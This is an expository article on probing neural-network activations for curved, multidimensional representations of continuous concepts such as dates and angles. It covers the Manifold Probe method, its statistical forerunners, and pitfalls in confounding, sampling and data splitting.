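# Probing neural networks for multidimensional features of continuous concepts

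## How a network can represent a continuous concept

Probing studies what a neural network represents internally. A researcher feeds the network many inputs for which some fact is known, records the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and trains a second, much simpler model to predict the fact from those numbers. If the simple model also succeeds on inputs outside its training set, the numbers contained the information in an accessible form. Early work mostly dealt with facts that are either true or false of an input, but many concepts, such as a song's release date, a city's latitude and longitude, or a colour's hue, have values that can be close together or far apart. Networks often represent such a concept as a curve or surface that bends through several dimensions, in which case a probe for a single direction misses part of it.

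### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one token position. We write x for this vector and p for the number of its entries, typically some thousands. Most of the activations discussed below come from the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is a vector to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the view of the transformer in which this stream is central.

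A linear probe is a function wᵀx + b, that is, a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. The researcher fixes a target in advance, say the release year, and picks the weights w and the constant b that make the squared prediction error as small as possible on a training set. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean),

computed on held-out data and then called test R². A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean has a negative score.

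A linear probe can predict a continuous concept accurately even when the network represents that concept along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe for this count, fitted after layer 1, reached an R² of 0.985. The researchers also computed the average layer 2 activation for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, and within those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve, something like a helix. The linear probe had found one direction along which the curve advances fairly steadily, so its high R² did not reveal the curve's shape in the other dimensions.

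### The concept and its manifold

The concept value z is the value that a concept takes for one input, such as the year 1975. The concept space Z is the set of all possible values, together with a notion of which values are near each other. Both are defined independently of any network. Time is a line, hue is a circle, places on Earth lie on a sphere, and colour with hue, saturation and lightness fills roughly a cylinder. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) adds an explicit distance to the space. The choice of distance determines which values count as close. For dates of the year, 31 December and 1 January are one day apart, although their day numbers differ by 364.

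A feature, in the sense used from here on, is any real-valued function f(z) of the concept value. The year itself is a feature of time. So is a function that equals 1 during the 1980s and 0 otherwise. (Much of the literature uses the word for a direction in activation space, or for the whole concept.)

The representation map φ takes each concept value z to a vector φ(z) in activation space. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) requires φ to send different values to different vectors. For a manifold, φ must also be continuous, so that a small change in z moves φ(z) only a little. The representation manifold is the set of all vectors φ(z) as z ranges over the concept space. If the concept space is closed and bounded, these conditions guarantee that the manifold has the same topology as the concept. An interval becomes a curve that never crosses itself, a circle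 becomes a closed loop, and a rectangle becomes a sheet.

A manifold's topology does not determine how much it bends, so the concept's own dimension, which is 1 for a year, can differ from d, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold. A straight wire has d = 1, a wire bent into an arc on a table top has d = 2, and a coiled spring has d = 3, yet one number gives the position along the wire in all three cases. Haiku's character count has a concept dimension of 1 and a d of about 6. The value of d is approximate because any such count depends on a cut-off, here 95% of the variance. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), warned against treating the dimensions excluded by such a cut-off as noise, since they may set the correct distances between points.

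Curves and loops appear in quite different networks. Modell and colleagues studied how layer 7 of GPT-2 small represents the years of the twentieth century, after removing most of the unrelated content from the activations. The years formed a curve in three dimensions, and their order along it matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. In the output of an OpenAI text-embedding model, colour names and dates of the year formed bent loops. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes a circle of weekdays. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a network that learns to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls about in a valley. Its activations trace a curve as the car's position, a single number, changes.

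Training can produce a curve where a straight line seems sufficient, partly because a curve makes neighbouring values easier to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if 150 counts were spaced evenly along a ray, either the last vector would be much longer than the first, which transformers handle poorly, or neighbouring counts would be so close together that noise would blur them. On a curve that winds through several dimensions, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be well separated. Giving every count its own dimension would also separate them, but it would take 150 dimensions to represent one number.

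Curves also help with computation. Haiku has to detect when the character count comes close to the line width. If each quantity were a single number on its own axis, a dot product would multiply the two, and the result would rise steadily with no natural threshold. With curves, an attention head (a component that compares token positions by dot products) can rotate one curve against the other so that the product peaks when the count is just short of the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this.

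### Many concepts in one activation

An activation never contains the year alone. The last token of a song title also carries the artist, the language, the fact that this is a song, and a great deal that nobody has a name for. The working assumption is superposition, the hypothesis that the representations of different concepts are added together in one activation vector. For a single concept of interest, Modell writes this as

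x = φ(z) + η(ξ).

Here ξ stands for everything about the input other than z, and η(ξ) is the nuisance part, everything in the activation that does not come from the concept being probed. A constant vector can be moved from one term to the other without changing their sum, so by convention φ(z) averages to zero over the data.

Olah's note separates two ideas in the popular claim that networks represent things linearly. The first is that every feature is a single direction. The second is that representations combine by addition, and that a stronger presence of something means a longer vector. Most of the mathematics depends only on the second idea, which a bent curve can satisfy just as well as a direction can.

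Although x is the sum of φ(z) and a nuisance part, a linear function of x would recover φ(z) badly or not at all if the nuisance part varied strongly along the directions in which the manifold lies. The usual explanation for why probes still work adds the assumption that only a few concepts are present in any one input and that different concepts occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so they interfere little. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves a bound showing that reading features off linearly is a meaningfully stronger requirement than storing them linearly, though a layer can still meet it for exponentially many features.

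Modell's analysis needs one more thing, and this one is about the dataset. The concept value z and the rest of the input ξ have to be statistically independent. The reason is visible if one averages the activations over all inputs that share a value z:

E[x | z] = φ(z) + E[η(ξ) | z].

Under independence, the last term is the same for every z, so the averages trace the manifold, shifted by a constant. Without independence, the last term can vary with z and change the shape of the curve. For example, if a dataset's songs from the 1950s are mostly jazz and those from the 1990s are mostly hip-hop, the curve reflects differences in genre as well as time.

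### The shape and the readable functions

Modell's method for finding such manifolds rests on a link between the shape of φ and the functions of z that a linear probe can predict. The link takes only a few lines to derive. Choose any d independent vectors u₁, …, u_d that span the subspace of the manifold. Every point φ(z) is then a combination of them, with coefficients that depend on z:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

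The coefficients f₁, …, f_d are features. Apply a linear probe to an activation and average over the nuisance part. What remains, apart from a constant, is

wᵀφ(z) = (wᵀu₁) f₁(z) + … + (wᵀu_d) f_d(z).

Because the vectors u₁, …, u_d are independent, we can choose probe weights w to produce any coefficients. A linear probe can therefore compute exactly the linear combinations of f₁, …, f_d, plus constants. The shape of the manifold determines this set of functions.

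The features can also be used to recover the manifold. If a researcher does not know φ but has found d independent features that span the readable set, each with mean zero, plotting the points (f₁(z), …, f_d(z)) gives the manifold up to a linear change of coordinates. This change can stretch, shear or rotate the shape, so a circle may become an ellipse, but it cannot straighten a bend, open a loop or remove a dimension. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, prove a similar theorem, that the geometry of the embedding fully defines the space of linearly representable functions. Modell removes the remaining ambiguity, at least when the assumptions above hold, by regressing the activations on the features. This recovers the vectors u₁, …, u_d, and therefore the manifold in its true position and proportions.

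Later layers may also need the extra dimensions to compute nonlinear functions of the concept. Modell and colleagues consider a network that has to represent a number z between 0 and 1 by vectors of length one. If later layers need only z itself, an arc in two dimensions is enough, with one coordinate proportional to z and the other chosen to keep the length at one. If they need every polynomial in z up to order p, the same construction takes p + 2 dimensions, and the curve has to bend through all of them. Since each layer acts on the residual stream largely through linear maps, a more bent curve gives later layers more functions to work with. This is a plausible reason for training to favour bends, though the construction cannot show that it is the actual one.

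### An angle on a circle

Suppose a network represents an angle θ, uniform on (−π, π), in the most natural way, as the point (cos θ, sin θ), with no nuisance part. A researcher then fits a linear probe to predict θ.

The probe can only use combinations a cos θ + c sin θ + b. The cosine is no help, because it is symmetric around zero while θ is antisymmetric, so their covariance vanishes. For the sine, the covariance with θ is 1, the variance of sin θ is 1/2 and the variance of θ is π²/3. The best prediction is therefore 2 sin θ, and its score is

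R² = 1² / (1/2 · π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

More data will not improve the linear probe for θ. It gives 30° and 150° the same prediction, and near ±180° it predicts roughly zero, an error of about 180°, the largest possible. The activations still encode the angle perfectly. The two-argument arctangent, a nonlinear function of the activation, returns θ without error, and linear probes for cos θ and sin θ both score exactly 1. The probe for θ fails because θ, as a function on the circle, jumps at ±180°, and no linear function of these activations has such a jump.

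Two variations show how the score behaves in more complicated cases. In the first, the nuisance part adds independent noise of variance 1/2 to each coordinate. In the second, there is no noise, but the network represents the angle as (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), which is still a closed loop but spans four dimensions.

| Target of the probe | Circle, no noise | Circle with noise | Loop in four dimensions |
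|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| cos θ or sin θ | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| cos 2θ or sin 2θ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A middling R² can thus come from a badly chosen target, noise, or both, and a single probe cannot distinguish between these causes. In the case shown in the last column, a researcher who guesses that the angle lies on a circle and probes for cos θ and sin θ gets two perfect scores but misses half of the dimensions.

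Researchers have run into the same problem with real networks. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, which could have been taken as evidence that the network did not represent the board linearly. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar false start with line breaking. Their first probes made little progress because they targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current position and the line width.

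### The order of the work

If researchers don't know the right target, they have to learn it from the data. They first collect inputs with known concept values z, chosen so that z is related as little as possible to everything else in the inputs, and record the activations at a given layer and token position. A method such as Modell's Manifold Probe then learns the features f(z) together with the linear functions that predict them from the activations. Finally, the researchers check how many features the activations predict on held-out data, and how well, and interpret what each feature means.

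Finding a manifold with a probe doesn't establish that the network uses it, since a probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the output. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Continuity needs a separate test, because the seven weekdays give only seven points and a smooth curve drawn through them is interpolation. Olah gives the example of "midnight on Tuesday". If the network represents it between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the curve between those two days reflects the network's representation.

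## Learning the features together with the probe

Researchers who know a manifold's shape in advance can choose the right targets for linear probes, such as cos θ and sin θ for a circle, but the shape is usually what they want to find out. The Manifold Probe, which Modell introduced in May 2026, therefore learns the targets along with the probe.

### The objective

The first feature solves the problem

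minimise E[(f(z) − wᵀx − b)²] over f, w and b,

subject to E[f(z)] = 0 and E[f(z)²] = 1.

Here E is the average over the population of inputs the data come from. An ordinary linear probe minimises the same error with f fixed. With real data, f has to come from a limited family, such as smooth splines, and penalties help prevent overfitting. But the logic is easier to follow with unlimited data and no restriction on f.

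The two constraints exclude trivial solutions. Without the variance constraint, f = 0, w = 0, b = 0 would minimize the error, making it exactly zero. Excluding f = 0 would not help, because dividing f, w and b by ten divides the error by a hundred, so the search would still shrink all three towards zero. Without the mean constraint, the constant function f(z) = 1 would minimize the error, because w = 0 and b = 1 predict it perfectly without using the activation.

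Fixing the length of w would be a worse way to prevent the collapse. For a given w, the best f is the average of wᵀx + b at each concept value, and the remaining error is the nuisance variance along w. Minimising this error would therefore give the direction with the least nuisance variance, even if the manifold had no extent in that direction.

When f has variance 1, the smallest error that a linear function of x can reach is 1 − R². The first feature f₁ is therefore the function of the concept that a linear probe predicts with the highest R². To find the second feature, the researcher solves the same problem but requires f to be uncorrelated with f₁, since otherwise the answer would be f₁ again. Each later feature must be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

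A second regression runs the other way, from the feature to the activation. For each learned feature f_k it solves

minimise E‖x − u f_k(z) − c‖² over the vectors u and c.

The solution u_k is the feature's encoding direction, the direction in which activations move when f_k grows. The weight vector w_k from the first regression is the feature's readout direction, which generally differs from u_k.

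### Why the features recover the manifold

Lemma 2 in Modell's paper states that these regressions recover the representation map φ if activations have the form x = φ(z) + η(ξ) and z is independent of ξ. To see why, fix w and b for a moment and let m(z) = E[wᵀx + b | z] be the average prediction at concept value z. The error splits into two parts:

E[(f(z) − wᵀx − b)²] = E[(f(z) − m(z))²] + E[Var(wᵀx | z)].

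Only the first part involves f, so the best f is as close to m as the constraints allow. That function is m shifted to mean 0 and rescaled to variance 1.

Under independence, E[x | z] is φ(z) plus a constant, so m(z) is wᵀφ(z) plus a constant. For any w, wᵀφ(z) is a linear combination of the manifold's coordinates c₁(z), …, c_d(z) in any basis of its subspace. The learned feature is a shifted and rescaled m, so it is also a linear combination of these coordinates.

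Modell's proof sets f₁ equal to m at this point, but the two are equal only up to a scale factor of R². When a target has variance 1, its covariance with its least-squares prediction is R², and m is proportional to f₁, so m(z) = R² f₁(z). The lemma still holds, because rescaling a function doesn't change its span, but the factor matters when plotting predictions against features. If R² is 0.5, for example, the predictions for inputs whose feature value is 2 average 1. Least squares shrinks predictions toward the mean when activations are noisy, so this shrinkage doesn't indicate that the manifold is small.

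For a later feature, the best f for a given w is m minus its components along the earlier features, again rescaled. The earlier features are combinations of c₁, …, c_d, so the new one is too. After d rounds, the learned features span all such combinations. Any further function uncorrelated with them has zero covariance with every entry of the activation, so its R² is zero. In the population, the first d R² values are therefore positive and the rest are zero. In a finite sample, the drop to zero is less sharp.

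The second regression has the solution

u_k = E[f_k(z)(x − E[x])],

because f_k has mean 0 and variance 1. The nuisance part contributes nothing to this average, since it is independent of z. What remains is E[f_k(z)φ(z)]. Since the learned features span the coordinates of the manifold, φ(z) is some combination of f₁(z), …, f_d(z), and because the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, averaging f_k(z)φ(z) picks out the vector that multiplies f_k. Adding up the pieces gives

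φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

The argument uses independence only to keep the mean of the nuisance part constant. The result still holds if the spread of the nuisance part changes with z, for example because the model represents old songs less reliably than new ones.

### What remains undetermined

The data determine φ(z), up to a constant shift, for the concept values they cover. They also determine the subspace that the manifold occupies and the set of functions that a linear probe can read. They do not determine a unique set of features, because rotating f₁ and f₂ into f₁cos α + f₂sin α and −f₁sin α + f₂cos α, and rotating u₁ and u₂ in the same way, leaves φ unchanged for every α.

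Ranking by R² selects one of these bases, up to the sign of each feature. If two features are equally predictable, however, the ranking doesn't distinguish between rotations of them. On a circle with equal noise in every direction, the first feature might be the cosine of the angle, the sine, or the cosine shifted by 37°, depending on random variation in the sample. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the second feature on such a list as a separate component of the network. Researchers can also use this freedom to rotate the features into a form that is easier to interpret.

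The probe can also miss features because it relies on averages. Suppose a network stores the year along one direction, with a positive sign for songs and a negative sign for films, and the data contain equally many of both in every year. The average activation is then the same in every year, and the probe finds nothing. Lemma 2 doesn't cover this network, which violates the superposition model because the effect of the year depends on the type of work. Sliced inverse regression, a statistical method from 1991 that also uses the average of x at each value of a response, has the same limitation. *Sliced Inverse Moment Regression Using Weighted Chi-Squared Tests for Dimension Reduction* (2008) notes that it cannot recover symmetric dependence, and describes successors that also use second moments. In the example above, fitting songs and films separately would reveal the problem.

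### An ellipse with uneven noise

Suppose the concept is an angle z, uniform on the circle, and

x = u₁ · √2 cos z + u₂ · √2 sin z + noise.

The factor √2 gives both features a variance of 1. The vectors u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1, so the manifold is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. The two noise terms are independent, with variance 4 along the long axis and 0.25 along the short one.

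Along the long axis, the feature contributes a variance of 2² = 4 and the noise another 4, so half of the variance comes from the feature and R² = 0.5. Along the short axis, the feature contributes a variance of 1 and the noise 0.25, so R² = 1/1.25 = 0.8. The readout weight is the covariance between activation and feature divided by the total variance, which gives 2/8 = 0.25 for the cosine and 1/1.25 = 0.8 for the sine.

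| | √2 cos z | √2 sin z |
|---|---|---|
| Length of encoding vector | 2 | 1 |
| Noise variance along that axis | 4 | 0.25 |
| R² | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Length of readout vector | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Place in the ranking | second | first |

The probe finds the short axis first because it ranks features by how predictable they are, which depends on the size of a feature's effect on the activations relative to the noise. A principal component analysis of the centroids (the average activations at each angle) would rank by size and put the long axis first. So a plot of a manifold in the probe's top three features can leave out a bend that is larger than anything in the plot, if the activations are noisy in that direction.

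The example also shows why the second regression is necessary. Plotting f₁ against f₂ gives a circle, because both have variance 1 by construction. Multiplying each feature by its encoding vector stretches the circle back into the ellipse, with half-axes of 2.83 and 1.41.

Modell defines a second map, which takes an activation instead of a concept value and replaces each f_k(z) by its prediction w_kᵀx + b_k. This map is useful for projecting single inputs into the manifold's subspace, but its outputs don't centre on the manifold because each prediction is scaled down by its own R². In the example, the projections average to an ellipse with half-axes of 1.41 and 1.13, which looks almost round. Even a perfect fit should therefore produce a cloud of projected test points that lies inside the fitted curve and has different proportions.

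### Readout and encoding directions

In the ellipse, the readout and encoding vectors lie along the same axes and differ only in length. If the noise in different entries of the activation is correlated, the two vectors point in different directions. Suppose an activation has two entries, (f + n, n), where the feature f and the noise n are independent and have variance 1. The first entry alone predicts f with an R² of 0.5. Subtracting the second entry removes the noise, so the readout w = (1, −1) predicts f perfectly. But the feature affects only the first entry, so the encoding vector is u = (1, 0). Someone who inspected the readout weights would wrongly conclude that both entries encode the feature equally.

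One formula connects the two. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

u = Cw and w = C⁻¹u.

The readout is the encoding vector corrected for the correlations and variances in everything else in the activation. The product wᵀu equals the R² of the feature, which is 0.25 · 2 = 0.5 and 0.8 · 1 = 0.8 for the values in the table.

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when decoding stimuli and decisions from brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that decoders assign weight to sources with no relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise. The standard remedy, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* credits to Haufe and colleagues, is to multiply the decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the data, as in u = Cw. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on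 event-related potentials* makes the same distinction for canonical correlation analysis, calling the weights spatial filters and the corresponding encoding vectors activation patterns.

The choice of vector also matters when changing a representation to see how the model responds. In the two-entry example, adding u = (1, 0) to an activation raises f by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Adding w = (1, −1) has the same effect as raising f by 2 and lowering n by 1. If n stands for another concept, the second edit changes that concept too, and an experimenter couldn't tell which change affected the output. Modell's steering vectors are points on the fitted manifold, so they consist of encoding directions.

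### When the concept and the rest are related

The assumption behind Lemma 2 is easy to violate. The dataset Modell uses for time contains 29,503 songs, films and books, and the mix of the three need not be the same every year. If it isn't, the mean of the nuisance part changes with the year, and the probe recovers φ(z) + E[η | z], up to a constant, with no way to separate the two terms from the fit.

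Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network represents whether a work is a song, as a 1 or a 0 in one entry, and represents nothing about its date. In the data, the share of songs rises steadily from 20% in 1950 to 80% in 2020, with equally many works in each year. The most predictable function of the year is then the share of songs, which is a straight line in z. Its variance over the years is 0.6²/12 = 0.03 and the variance of the song entry is 0.25, so R² = 0.03/0.25 = 0.12. A researcher would mistakenly report a weak linear representation of the release year. The result would hold on a held-out test set, because a random split gives both halves the same imbalance, and a larger dataset would only make the estimate more precise.

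If the network does represent the year, the imbalance shifts every point of the curve along the difference between songs and other works. If the share of songs peaks around 1985, this shift would bend the curve towards the song direction and back, and could add a dimension to it.

Linear probes in general are susceptible to this kind of error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a dense probe can combine correlates of a property from across the activation, and that even randomly initialised networks make broad families of functions linearly readable. Learning the target increases the risk, because the search also covers functions of the concept and selects the one that the correlates predict best.

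Balancing gives every year the same mix of types. The researcher either discards works until the mixes match, or weights each work by the overall share of its type divided by that type's share in its year. In the example, a song from 1950 gets the weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and any other work from 1950 gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With these weights, the share of songs is 50% in every year, and the spurious R² of 0.12 falls to zero.

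The alternative is to condition on the type, most simply by fitting the probe separately to songs, films and books. Each fit then has less data, but comparing them tests the superposition model. If representations add, the three curves should have the same shape and differ only by a shift, at least where the types don't differ in other ways. Another version keeps all the data together and subtracts the average for the work's type from both the activations and the candidate functions of the year. It also includes the type in the second regression. Subtracting the average from the activations alone would distort the curve, because songs in this dataset are more recent on average, so the average song activation contains part of the year's representation. *Conditional canonical correlation estimation based on covariates with random forests* (2020) develops a more flexible approach for cases where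 the strength of the relation itself varies with other variables.

Both repairs work only for properties that someone has thought of and labelled. Balancing songs against films does not balance genre, the language of the title or the fame of the artist. Weighting also fails where there is no overlap. There were no hip-hop records in 1955, so weighting cannot give 1955 the same share of hip-hop as 1995. It is also unclear whether some properties belong to the nuisance part. If a network places a title in the 1960s because it sounds like the 1960s, one could call that sound either a confounder or the evidence for the network's estimate of the date. Probing cannot determine which description is right, so a report on a fitted manifold should at least state which properties the researcher balanced.

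If year and genre were correlated in the network's training data, the network may represent them in overlapping directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies how such correlations shape superposition. Balancing the probing data doesn't remove this overlap, and shouldn't, because the overlap is a property of the network. Lemma 2 still applies when φ and η share directions. The overlap lowers R², since variation in genre acts as noise on the year, but it doesn't bias the recovered curve.

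### How the choice of concept values changes the ranking

The constraints E[f] = 0 and E[f²] = 1, as well as R², depend on the distribution of z in the data, which usually reflects how the data happened to be collected. Under the superposition model, changing this distribution shifts the recovered φ(z) by at most a constant, as long as the data still cover the same values of z, but it can change every feature and the order in which the features appear.

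In the ellipse, cos² z and sin² z each average 0.5 when the angles are uniform. Suppose the researcher instead samples mostly angles near 0° and 180°, equally often on either side, so that cos² z averages 0.9 and sin² z averages 0.1. The cosine now accounts for a variance of 7.2 along the long axis, where the noise variance is still 4, so its R² rises from 0.5 to 0.64. The sine accounts for a variance of 0.2 against a noise variance of 0.25, and its R² falls from 0.8 to 0.44, so the long axis now comes first even though the network hasn't changed.

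This effect is easy to overlook with dates. Suppose activations move by one unit along a separate axis for works from the 1950s, with a noise variance of 0.1 on that axis. If the 1950s supply a seventh of the works, the feature "is from the 1950s" has an R² of 0.55. If they supply 2%, it has an R² of 0.16 and ranks lower among the features. An early decade can therefore seem poorly represented because the dataset contains few works from it. This doesn't affect comparisons of R² between layers of one network on the same inputs, but comparisons between datasets require weighting the concept values to a common distribution, such as a uniform one.

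Weighting by year alone can't create a confound where there was none. *On Measure Transformed Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2011) gives the more general result that two independent variables stay independent if the weight is a function of one times a function of the other. They may become dependent under a filter that can't be factored this way. For example, a researcher might keep only the works that the model dates correctly. If those include only famous works from the 1950s but both famous and obscure works from 2015, fame is related to year in the filtered data, even if it wasn't before.

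### The statistical ancestors

Statisticians have studied the first regression of the Manifold Probe under several names. If f can be any linear combination of chosen basis functions h₁(z), …, h_m(z), such as splines, and there are no penalties, then finding f and w is canonical correlation analysis between the columns h(z) and the activations x. This method, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds a linear combination of each set of variables so that the correlation ρ between the two combinations is as high as possible. Rescaling either combination doesn't change ρ. When f has variance 1 and w is scaled to minimise the squared error, that error is 1 − ρ², so minimising it maximises the correlation, and the R² of each feature is a squared canonical correlation.

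Canonical correlation analysis requires each new pair to be uncorrelated with the earlier pairs on both sides, but Modell states this constraint only for the features. The constraint on the readouts follows from it. The covariance between two readouts w_jᵀx and w_kᵀx is w_jᵀCw_k = w_jᵀu_k, which is the covariance of m_j(z) with f_k(z). This is zero because m_j is a multiple of f_j, which is uncorrelated with f_k. *Sparse canonical correlation analysis from a predictive point of view* (2015) describes a common way to compute the pairs, which is to regress each side on the current combination from the other side until neither combination changes.

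Two decades before the Manifold Probe, Fung, He and colleagues (2002) proposed a method close to its unpenalised form in *Dimension Reduction Based on Canonical Correlation*. They computed canonical correlations between a B-spline basis of a response y and a set of predictors x, and described the procedure as sliced inverse regression with splines in place of slices. They wanted to find the few combinations of predictors that matter for y, for example in explaining the tuition fees of American colleges, so they kept the readout directions and not the encoding directions. Their guarantee that these directions are the right ones requires the predictors' conditional means to be linear. Modell's guarantee requires additivity and independence instead, because in probing the concept value helps to produce the activation, and the aim is to learn how it does so.

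Fung and colleagues also tested how many correlations are real. In simulations with one true dimension, normal predictors and 500 observations, the usual chi-square test gave the right number of dimensions in 284 of 300 samples. A test based on the asymptotic distribution of single eigenvalues added one or two spurious dimensions in 68 of the 300. Modell avoids such tests by scoring each feature on held-out data.

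Learning the target through a regression is an older idea still. In *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation* (1982; journal version 1985), Breiman and Friedman looked for a function θ of the response and functions of the predictors that minimise the squared error divided by the variance of θ. Dividing by the variance prevents the collapse to zero, as Modell's constraint does. With one predictor X and a response Y, their alternating conditional expectations (ACE) algorithm repeats two updates. It replaces the function of X by E[θ(Y) | X], then replaces θ by the conditional expectation of that function given Y, rescaled to variance 1. *Maximal correlation and optimal transformations of probability distributions in tensor-train format* (2026) uses the fact that the optimal pair is a fixed point of these updates.

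The rescaled update for θ is also the first step in the proof of Lemma 2. ACE becomes the unpenalised probe if we replace E[θ(Y) | X] with a linear regression on the activations and leave the other step unchanged. *Nonparametric Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2015) calls this mixed kind of canonical correlation analysis partially linear.

Breiman and Friedman tested the algorithm on 200 points generated from y = exp(sin x + ε/2), where ε is standard normal noise. It produced curves close to log y and sin x without being given their form. Over 100 such datasets, its estimate of the highest achievable correlation averaged 0.808, against a true value of 0.8165, so the freedom to choose both functions caused surprisingly little overfitting. This is reassuring for probes that learn a function of the target as well, though the test had only one predictor and a network's activation has thousands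 of entries.

The probe learns a free function of the year but only a linear function of the activation. If both functions were free, the probe would measure the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any two functions of two variables can reach. This equals 1 whenever some function of one variable matches some non-constant function of the other. Almost any activation from which the year can be worked out would then get a perfect score, and we would learn nothing about the shape of the representation. Restricting the readout to linear functions ties the learned features to the coordinates of the manifold. It also avoids a harder estimation problem. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes that one modern method for the fully free case has to estimate the joint density of the two sets of variables, which is more difficult than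 finding the transformations themselves.

If the concept takes only a few values, such as the seven weekdays, a feature is a list of seven numbers, called scores. Choosing the scores together with the regression weights is optimal scoring, which Hastie, Tibshirani and Buja (1994), in *Flexible Discriminant-Analysis by Optimal Scoring*, used to turn classification into regression. *Deflation-Free Optimal Scoring* (2026) fixes the scale of the scores and requires each list to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, as the Manifold Probe does. The resulting readouts are those of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions in which the groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. Seven group averages span at most six dimensions once their overall mean is subtracted, so a probe for weekdays can find at most six features, however rich the representation. Hastie, Buja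 and Tibshirani (1995), in *Penalized Discriminant Analysis*, added smoothness penalties to the weights for inputs such as images, in which neighbouring entries are related. Modell's probe puts the smoothness penalty on f instead, because neighbouring years are related while neighbouring entries of an activation have no special relation.

None of this older work explains which arrangements of activations make a continuous variable easy to read. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) study this question using statistical physics in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*. They group activations into P clouds, one for each level of the variable, and ask how many dimensions N a linear readout needs to predict every point's label to within a tolerance ε. (They call each cloud a manifold, but here the word means the curve through the clouds' centres.) The capacity is the largest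 ratio P/N at which such a readout exists. For spherical clouds, it falls as their radius grows relative to the spread of the centres, and as the clouds extend into more dimensions. The capacity for an object's size and position was higher in recordings from macaque visual area V4 than in the raw image, and higher still in recordings from the inferior temporal cortex. The theory takes the labels as given, so it doesn't learn features. It also requires accuracy at every point, whereas R² measures it on average. But it does provide a count of the neurons required and a baseline for judging a fit. When each cloud is a single point and the tolerance is zero, the capacity is 1, because a linear map can send up to N independent points to any labels. An unpenalised probe with fewer inputs than activation entries can therefore fit every candidate feature perfectly on its training data, so R² can't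 meaningfully rank them.

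## Fitting the probe to data

For finite datasets, Modell gives a closed-form solution with fixed penalties on f and w, and an iterative algorithm that also sets the penalties. Modell names a code repository, alexandermodell/maniprobe. The researcher can make mistakes earlier, when picking the activations and splitting the data, that neither method can repair.

### Layer, token and prompt

Probes are usually fitted to activations at the last token of the name that carries the concept value, because in a model that processes text left to right, this is the first token whose activations can depend on the whole name. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the datasets of works and places that Modell reuses, and recorded this token's activations at every layer. Their linear probes for dates and coordinates improved through the first half of the layers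 and then levelled off, so a layer near the middle is a sensible first try. For news headlines, probing a full stop appended to the headline worked better than probing the headline's last token.

The surrounding text also matters, though the evidence is mixed on how much. In Gurnee and Tegmark's tests on Llama-2-70b, asking for the release date before giving the title made little difference, while putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for the positions of stars and constellations on the sky. After prompts about what lies near an object in the night sky, the eight largest principal components of the activations predicted the object's position well in most models. After generic prompts, such as asking what the object is known for, these components contained almost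 nothing about position. The two findings may be compatible, because Gurnee and Tegmark probed the full activation, and a prompt can change how much of the variance a concept accounts for without changing whether a probe can find it.

The layer with the highest R² may not be the one where changing the activation has the most effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, chose layer 8 of Llama-2-7B for people's birth years because interventions worked best there. Comparing 32 layers by any criterion on the test set and reporting the best one inflates the score a little, so layers are best compared on a separate validation set.

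### Splitting the data

Modell fits the probe on a random half of the inputs and computes R² on the other half. A random split is fair only if the inputs are independent of each other. Berdnikov and Liokumovich combined 188 objects with 25 prompts, which gave 4,700 activations, and a random split would have put practically every object in both halves. They therefore tested each object with a regression fitted only to the others. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot-control models, splits by whole episodes because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Inputs for song titles include the artist, so a probe fitted on some Queen songs can predict the 1970s for another Queen song from the band's name alone. Splitting by artist shows how much of the R² depends on the artist's name.

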